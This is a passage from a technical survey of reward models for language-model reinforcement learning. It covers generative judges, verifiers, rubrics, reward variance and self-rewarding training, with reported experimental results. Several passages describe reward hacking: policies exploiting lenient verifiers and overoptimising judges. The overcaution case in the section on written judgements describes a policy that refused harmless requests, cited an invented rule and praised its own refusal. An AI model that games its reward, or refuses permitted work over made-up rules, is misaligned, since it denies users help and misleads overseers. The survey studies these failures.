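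The finished R1 did use two scalar reward models in training, for prompts without a checkable answer. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning. The safety model learned from responses labelled safe or unsafe, and its score covered the reasoning as well. The researchers used both models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while R1's results on Codeforces programming problems fell.

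### Where checking by program stops

For tasks that no program can check, such as writing, Guo and colleagues used supervised data from human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They say that scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward is an open challenge.

Programs can also misjudge answers that are plainly right or wrong, for example when two equations look different but mean the same thing. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a widely used checking program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them.

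A 4-billion-parameter model was then trained on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, with three different verifiers tried as the reward. Its average score on a set of maths and science tests rose from 13.3% to 16.3% with math-verify and to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI. The score fell to 9.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, although that verifier agreed with people on 83% of the disputed cases.

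The likely reason is that the small verifier accepted more wrong answers. It recognised right answers as often as GPT-OSS-120B did, about 92–93% of the time, but 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The policy can exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, whereas rejecting right answers slows learning down. On a second training set, where most answers were plain numbers, the choice of verifier hardly mattered.

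### Judgements in words

A scalar reward model computes a score in a single pass through the network. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement in words, often after reasoning, and a program reads a score from the text.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) gave the idea a simple form. The model reads a problem, a proposed solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". This needs no added layer, because predicting the next token is what the network already does. In the fuller version, the model first writes out a check $c$ of the solution. Since one check may miss an error that another finds, the score averages over $K$ of them:

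$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

If three checks end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, the score is their average, 0.65. The third check may be the only one that detected a mistake, so averaging is not always the best way to combine the probabilities.

A judge that generates text can score one response at a time (pointwise), compare two (pairwise), or compare several (listwise). In any of these formats, it can also receive a reference answer or a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues compared formats on chat prompts, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and an unchanged copy as the judge. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt.

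| Format | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each response against one chosen at random | 14 | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Every pair, in both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Every set of three | 56 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

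The percentages are win rates against a fixed opponent, as judged by GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Comparing responses with one another generally helped, most clearly on the hard prompts, where scoring them one by one brought no gain. Pairwise comparison requires seven times as many judgements as pointwise scoring.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

Prompting a model to judge works up to a point, but its judgements can become unreliable as the policy's responses change. J1 (2025), a recipe from Meta, trains the judge by the method that produced R1. For a preference pair, it works like this:

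1. The judge reads a prompt and two responses. A label, hidden from it, records which response is better.
2. It writes several judgements of the same pair, each with its own reasoning and a verdict at the end.
3. A program gives each judgement a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO uses these rewards to make the correct judgements likelier.

The judge's verdict can be checked against the label, like a maths answer against the known solution, so judging has a verifiable reward even when writing the response does not. But a judge trained on noisy human labels is also rewarded for reproducing their mistakes.

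DeepSeek-GRM (2025) applies the same idea to a pointwise judge that writes its own rubric for each prompt, then criticises and scores the responses. It can judge the same responses several times and combine the scores, using a separate model to select which judgements count. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with this separate model, the 27-billion-parameter version ranked 90.4% of pairs correctly on RewardBench and 67.2% on PPE-Preference, a set of 16,000 human-labelled pairs from real conversations.

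Those tests measure ranking, but Aggarwal and colleagues also test whether a judge trained this way improves a policy, using Meta's RLLM, which they present in the same paper as their work on verifiers. They took maths problems that math-verify cannot check, sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen3-1.7B and had GPT-OSS-120B mark each response right or wrong. They trained Qwen3-32B on 18,774 of these examples to judge responses without seeing a reference answer, then trained Qwen3-1.7B on the judge's scores for up to 1,000 steps.

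| Source of reward | Average over five maths competitions |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2% |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7 billion parameters) | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on other models' responses | 40.4–41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | 43.4% |

The comparison with scalar models is uneven, because the scalar models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had not trained on these problems or on this policy's responses. Size does not fully explain the difference, though, since an untrained copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy was a better source of reward than any of them. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters was no better than the scalar models, so writing a judgement helps only if the model reasons well.

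The policy did slightly worse when the judge was trained on other models' responses than when the judge was only prompted, even though training made the judge more accurate on responses like those it trained on. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' findings on drift, but the differences are only one to three points on competitions of about 30 problems each.

### The judge as a policy

A reward model trained by reinforcement learning is itself a policy. This makes it easier for one network to serve as both policy and reward model, as in DeepSeek-V4, but it also means that the reward model has the problems of a policy.

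A reward model trained by reinforcement learning has to explore, and it learns nothing from a pair of responses that it misjudges every time. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own responses, its accuracy barely changed, and a policy trained on its scores did no better than one trained on scores from the same model when it was only prompted to judge.

A reward model's judgements can also grow longer, as R1-Zero's responses did, when more reasoning leads to more correct verdicts. Their length matters more than that of ordinary responses because training a policy requires so many judgements.

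The most serious difficulty is that a judge with only two possible verdicts can often be right by luck. Suppose a judge reasons soundly about 60 pairs out of 100 and gets them all right, but reasons badly about the other 40. About 20 of those 40 verdicts will still be right by luck. A quarter of its 80 correct verdicts then come from bad reasoning, which training reinforces as strongly as the sound reasoning behind the rest. Lucky successes are much rarer on maths problems because they have many more possible answers.

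### Checking the reasoning as well as the verdict

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with human critiques, which are scarce because they are expensive to write. Of their 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 came with one. From these, a helper model called MetaCritic learned to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points of each kind, the critique's quality is

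$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so an incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 0.67. A judgement with the wrong verdict earns 0 however good its critique, and one with the right verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of $q$. Among correct judgements, those with better reasons therefore get more reinforcement.

MetaCritic also helps with exploration. When every judgement of a pair is wrong, the judge tries again after seeing the key points and the marks for one of its failed critiques, but not the correct verdict. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one, so the group provides a training signal.

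On seven tests of reward models, a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 62.9% before training, 65.9% after training on verdicts alone and 69.2% after training with EnGRICH, which also rewards critique quality. Among a 12-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts, 17% came with unreliable critiques, compared with 26% when Li and colleagues removed that reward. GPT-5.5 rated the critiques' reliability by comparing them with human ones. Some of the improvement may come from the knowledge of a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, which turned the human critiques into the key points that MetaCritic learned from.

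*ReflectRM* trains a judge to compare its own analyses, without using human critiques. The judge writes several analyses of a pair of responses, and Qin and colleagues match one that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict. The judge then trains on a 4:1 mixture of ordinary preference pairs and these analysis pairs, learning to pick the better response or the better analysis. In use, it writes eight analyses and compares the one it generated most confidently with each of the other seven. The analyses that win these comparisons vote on the verdict.

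Across four tests, a 4-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 72.7% to 73.5% with training on verdicts alone, to 75.2% with the pairs of analyses added, and to 76.4% with voting. Voting requires 15 pieces of writing per verdict instead of one. The method also has a weakness that EnGRICH avoids. It treats an analysis as better because its verdict was right, even if the judge reached that verdict by luck. The comparison can teach the judge which arguments tend to go with correct verdicts, but the method doesn't check whether a particular argument is true.

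### What a written judgement costs

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and response in one forward pass, which handles all the tokens in parallel. A written judgement needs that pass and then another for each token it writes, one after the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason at three lengths and measured how well their scores agreed with those of GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

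| Average length of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

If a prompt and response total 1,500 tokens, writing 982 more increases computation by about two thirds. Running time increases by more, because the reward model needs nearly a thousand sequential passes instead of one for every response the policy samples. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on 32 GPUs, as many as they used for policy training, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. With pairwise judgements, training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

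### Written judgements as training rewards

These judges have provided useful rewards in short training runs. Li and colleagues used judges from each method to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. The policy's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge but fell to 83.7% with the judge trained on verdicts alone.

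*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a written judgement to a verifiable reward. The agent searches the web and runs code, and a check of its final answer gives the same reward to an attempt that failed at the last step as to one that was hopeless throughout. The reward model writes its reasoning, a critique and a score from 0 to 1, and 0.3 times that score is added to the result of the answer check. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the agent scored 34.0% when trained with the answer check alone and 36.9% with the score added. It reached 43.7% when it also practised revising its attempts in response to the critiques, which it received only during training. That version also trained on twice as many attempts per question, which may account for part of the gain.

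Liu and colleagues used the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, some of which scored responses immediately and some of which reasoned first, and then trained policies against each judge. The two kinds of judge looked about equally good on held-out responses. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first had 85.9.

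Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern, in which the training score approaches the maximum while the gold score falls. Using a larger judge delayed the fall, but adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. When the judge reasoned, the gold score kept rising, and it rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, even after several attempts to add warnings against them to its instructions. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

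Overoptimisation still occurred with reasoning judges in this experiment, but the gold judge's scores did not reveal it. The smaller judges had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and they probably learned its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation, the gold score fell, as it usually does under overoptimisation.

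This result weakens any evidence that relies on a language model's judgement, including RLLM's chat results, which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judged. RLLM's maths results are safer because they count correct answers. A run of 100 steps would have missed the trick, which appeared much later.

### Rubrics

Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt, which gave the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge specific points to check. The rubrics raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

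Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, leave as little as possible to the judge's discretion. Their policy answers questions about images, and each question has its own rubric. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number on a chart, a language model copies the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead. A judge scores the remaining criteria without seeing the image, since with the image it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no reward.

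They also trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for valid formatting and for matching the scores of several stronger models. The judge reached 95% accuracy on individual criteria. With three training sets, the policy averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% when a program checked only the final answer. These gains are small, and for both methods the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks. In separate audits, combining program checks with restricted information reduced the number of failed responses that the reward model accepted.

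## 2025–2026: which reward models teach a policy well

Developers usually choose a reward model by how accurately it ranks held-out pairs of responses. *RewardBench* (2024) made this easy by publishing a leaderboard and a fixed set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. This method assumes that a reward model that ranks pairs more accurately will also produce a better policy.

Reward models that score higher on ranking tests do not always train better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that did about equally well on several ranking tests. Each then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but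 on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the results of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Better reward models sometimes produce better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe and the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest led to the best Arena-Hard scores and to about 3% higher accuracy on a maths competition than the smallest. The smallest mainly pushed the policy towards longer responses. This is evidence against InstructGPT's choice of a small reward model. However, a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better Arena-Hard score.

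A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it teaches a policy, for two reasons. The benchmark's response pairs come from other models, and often from other prompts, whereas in training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses. Accuracy also reflects only which response scored higher, but a policy gradient depends on how much higher.

### The same ranking at two speeds

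Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the second reason. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ across the responses that the current policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. Suppose a policy writes each of four responses 25% of the time, and two reward models rank them identically:

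| Response | Wide scores | Advantage | Narrow scores | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.005 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 | −0.01 | −0.015 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and a plain policy gradient step changes that logit by the step size times the response's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, one step on the wide scores raises the probability of A from 25% to 35%. One step on the narrow scores raises it to 25.1%, so training with the second reward model takes about a hundred steps to match one step with the first. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training can't close the gap. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best possible policy under the narrow scores produces A only 33% of the time, compared with almost always under the wide scores.

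Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward, including true reward, grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance at the start of training, so cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for policies with one logit per response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one trains it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single excellent response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

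Best-of-$n$ sampling does not have this problem. It depends only on which response scores highest, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

GRPO also removes much of the difference between wide and narrow scores. It divides by the standard deviation, so both get the same advantages and move the policy equally fast. The danger is that this also amplifies noise. If the narrow scores contain random errors of about 0.01, the order of the four responses is largely random, and GRPO reinforces that order at full strength, whereas a plain gradient would barely reinforce it. Razin and colleagues raise the same worry about multiplying all rewards by a constant, though doing so did not change their results in preliminary runs.

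### Variance and accuracy in practice

To test the theory, they treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true rewards. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt. The policy gradient method subtracted a baseline from the rewards but did not divide by each group's standard deviation.

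| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, partly shrunk | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During roughly the first pass over the training prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. The learned models lost this lead with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall. Half a pass into training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with the average of variance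 and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a model built to be accurate but slow to teach. Variance alone also predicted less in the other experiments, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.26 in two runs with a smaller policy. GRPO would undo the shrinking on each prompt, so the model with shrunken rewards should teach as well as ArmoRM.

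In the experiments with four public reward models, the best one depended on the policy being trained. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four for a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, but the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The best choice also changed with the policy under GRPO. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy but were often wrong. Training with it raised its own score the most, but raised the true reward the least or nearly the least.

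### Errors that help

A wrong score can also matter more or less depending on what the policy currently writes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can move towards the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
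| A wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually harmless: the response loses probability anyway |
| A response the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless while it stays rare |
| A mediocre but likely response gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The helpful case is the surprising one, and one simulation shows how it works. A policy chooses among five responses. The best has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so each response's advantage equals its reward. A response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the mediocre response and $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ for the best. The mediocre response's logit grows so much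 faster that the best response at first becomes less likely, despite its higher reward. Once the policy almost always gives the mediocre response, the average reward is close to 0.8 and there is hardly any gradient to move the policy toward the best one.

If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. Only the best response is now above average, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that do not influence one another's logits.

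These cases are harmless only within limits. Giving the best response a below-average score does damage. The guarantee for rare responses also weakens exponentially with training time, which fits Gao and colleagues' scaling curves, where a proxy's errors did most of their damage late in training.

Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving partial credit, with half the reward for each instruction, could leave the policy following only the easy one. Rewarding the policy only when it followed both could teach both, but in the example they highlight, this worked in about half of the runs and taught neither instruction in the rest.

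### A more forgiving measure of accuracy

Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy, a measure that doesn't count harmless errors against a reward model. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if the chosen response outscores every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below $\bar V$, the average score of the policy's own responses to that prompt. If the chosen response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4 and the policy's responses average 1.0, the ranking is wrong, but the example still counts as correct because training would discourage both responses. A weighted version gives more importance to responses the policy is likely to write.

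They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the weighting did not help consistently. Every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, correlated negatively with the gains and predicted them even less well than accuracy on the policy's own training prompts.

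### Selecting responses and changing weights

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested its own benchmark against both main uses of a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25%. One of the six domains also checks the gaps between scores. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally right, so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap between any right answer and any wrong one. A reward model without this property can produce high-variance rewards that teach the policy nothing useful.

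In best-of-16 sampling, the benchmark's scores for 113 reward models correlated well (0.87) with the quality of the responses those models selected. Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. That policy was the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which scored 54.1 before PPO. The two result columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

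| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tülu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Benchmark scores for the nine ordinary Tülu reward models varied by almost 20 points, but this made no visible difference after PPO. The three Llama models had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best responses, yet barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with four other accuracy measures.

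Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They define lineage narrowly, treating Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as different lineages even though both derive from the same pretrained network and differ only in later training. However, nobody used the Llama reward models to train a Llama policy, so those models may be poor sources of reward for PPO whatever the policy. Razin and colleagues also improved Pythia policies with reward models built on Gemma and Llama, so a mismatch does not always prevent improvement. A mismatch might do harm because reward models slightly favour text from the model they started from, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test, and this could pull the policy towards another model's style.

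The flat results among the nine may also hide some differences, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint over several training settings. A policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept its gains.

### Long reports

Agents that search the web and write research reports need reward models that can judge several thousand tokens at a time. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 331 sets of two to four reports that answered the same question and differed in length by at most 10%. Language models had scored the reports against detailed rubrics, and people with or studying for doctorates removed cases where they disagreed completely.

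| Reward model | Type | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 92% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 82% | 91% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 68% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained for RewardBench 2 | Scalar | 66% | 70% |
| Matter 7B | Implicit | 44% | 42% |

Generative models clearly outperformed scalar ones, perhaps partly because language models also produced the labels. Most of the scalar models were also far smaller, although the one with 70 billion parameters did little better than the one with 8 billion. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

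Liu and colleagues find that results on the benchmark broadly follow those on RewardBench 2, but not when different types of model are compared. The Skywork model scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on RewardBench 2 (84.1% to 77.7%) but lower on reports (61.6% to 78.9% on average).

The generative models did well only when they compared the reports side by side. Scoring each report separately lowered accuracy on pairs by about 25 points, mostly because the scores clustered at 80 and 85. In policy training, this clustering is the low-variance problem again, because GRPO gets no training signal if a judge gives all eight reports in a group 80. In side-by-side judging, changing the order of the reports shifted accuracy by up to 7 points.

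### Testing a reward model with its policy

Developers can test a policy on its own by grading its results on tasks, but a reward model's value depends on the policy, algorithm and prompts used in training, so a single leaderboard rank cannot capture it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap", and reports that its scores track best-of-$n$ and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

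A more informative test is to have the reward model score the policy's own responses to its training prompts. Shang and colleagues needed only ten responses per prompt to estimate the policy's average score, which took a small fraction of the compute used for training. The same samples show how often scores tie and how far apart they are. The test must be repeated as the policy changes, and because the correlations in their experiments were weak, it cannot replace a trial run with independent checks along the way. In *R-Align*, the reward kept rising, so only such checks revealed the collapse.

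Public benchmarks remain useful for ruling out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the three Tülu models that scored 42% or less all produced worse policies than the nine ordinary ones. To choose among the rest, they recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the model itself.

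## 2024–2026: one model trained in both roles

OpenAI tried to train one network as both policy and reward model in 2019, but the attempt failed because there were too few labels. Researchers returned to the idea in 2024. Generative reward models need no scoring layer, so one network could now fill both roles with a different prompt for each.

As in 2019, the main attraction was that the judge changes whenever the policy does. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "competence mismatch" for the gap between a frozen reward model and an improving policy. A shared network might also need fewer human labels than retraining a separate reward model, because practice in one role could help in the other. Developers also have only one model to load and serve.

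### Three rounds of self-judging

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they asked a fine-tuned model to assess answers that people had already ranked, and kept the assessments that agreed with the human ranking. The result was the round 1 model. Each later round had four steps:

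1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response out of 5, three times over, and the scores are averaged. The five points cover relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The best and worst responses become a preference pair, and DPO trains the next model on these pairs.

| | Answers only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
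|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Not reported | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Response pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The writing clearly improved, and the researchers' blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4's verdicts. Responses also became 2.3 times as long between rounds 1 and 3, which may explain part of the gain, since judges tend to favour longer ones. Maths and logical reasoning improved little.

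The evidence on judging is weaker. Most of the improvement came in round 1, from the human rankings. The two rounds of self-judging added only three points, on a test set of 541 examples. Those rounds did not train judging directly, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it improved because the model got better at following instructions in general. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered far more. With a different five-point scale, the model fine-tuned on answers alone ranked 26.6% of pairs correctly instead of 65.1%.

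Later projects also tried to train the model to judge better. Wu and colleagues had the model judge its own judgements, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). The 2025 paper has the model judge solutions step by step, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on maths.

DeepSeek also used self-judging in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions by voting over several judgements. On RewardBench, V3 scored 87.0% with single judgements and 89.6% with a vote over six judgements.

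### Learning to judge and to write in one run

Yuan and colleagues alternated between generating data and training on it. Lu and colleagues instead trained both skills together, using GRPO for three kinds of task:

| Prompt | What the model writes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A maths or coding problem | A solution | A program's check |
| A question with responses already ranked | A score for each response | Agreement with the known ranking |
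| An open-ended request | A response | The score that the same model gives it |

The measure of agreement in the second row is Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose the known ranking is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6. It has two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the reward is 1/3.

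For an open-ended request, the model writes eight responses, then reads all eight in a single prompt and scores them. The model gains nothing by raising all the scores by the same amount, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Lu and colleagues left open-ended requests out of the first 100 steps so that the model had some practice as a judge before its scores counted.

They compared URPO with ordinary GRPO guided by a separate, frozen reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B with no instruction training:

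| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| GRPO, generative reward model | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| URPO | 44.8% | 35.7% |

A program checked the maths answers in all three training runs, so better judging can't directly explain URPO's lead in maths. Ranking other models' answers may have taught the policy something useful, or the warm-up may have helped. On Qwen3-8B, URPO had no lead in maths (39.6%, against 39.8% for the generative reward model), but it was still ahead on AlpacaEval. On Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning collapsed until the researchers switched to a version with extra training in reasoning. URPO then led on both measures.

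They also varied the data mixture and tested the resulting judges on RewardBench:

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% |
| Reasoning and open-ended, no preference data | 62.4% |
| Preference data only, separate generative reward model | 83.6% |
| Preference and open-ended | 84.7% |
| Preference and reasoning | 85.2% |

Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge. Lu and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards are not enough to produce a reliable judge, at least when starting from an untrained base model.

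The paper also presents the 85.2% score as evidence that a judge can improve by judging its own answers. But that run had no open-ended requests, so the model never scored its own responses, and it reached only 31.4% on AlpacaEval. The paper credits the reasoning problems for the better judging, yet the run without reasoning problems scored almost as well. The results show that one network can learn to judge about as well as a specialised reward model, but they don't show that judging its own answers improves its judging.

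### Rewarding a judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside labels to train Qwen3-8B as a judge. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, which make six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for 24 judgements in total. A response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

The judge's reward comes from the same results. Suppose responses A, B, C and D are each in 12 comparisons and win 10, 7, 5 and 2 of them. A judgement in favour of A over B agrees with this ranking and earns 1, while the opposite judgement earns −1. GRPO then trains the network on both the responses and the judgements.

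This reward measures consistency, not accuracy, and a judge that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent. Ou and colleagues therefore count a win only if the two responses differ in length by less than about 20%, and give more credit to shorter winners. Without this rule, summaries soon grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000. When the order of the responses wasn't swapped, the judge came to favour whichever it read second. These rules block two known biases, but a consistent preference for something else, such as a confident tone, would still earn full reward.

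On AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates adjusted for length, the ablations gave:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Full method | 59.9% |
| No reward for judging | 54.5% |
| No reward for writing | 51.5% |
| No swapped order | 54.0% |

Most of the gain disappeared without the judge's reward, so training the model to judge seems to help it write. Self-Rewarding reached only 51.3% in the same comparison, but Ou and colleagues had removed the human-labelled seed data it relies on.

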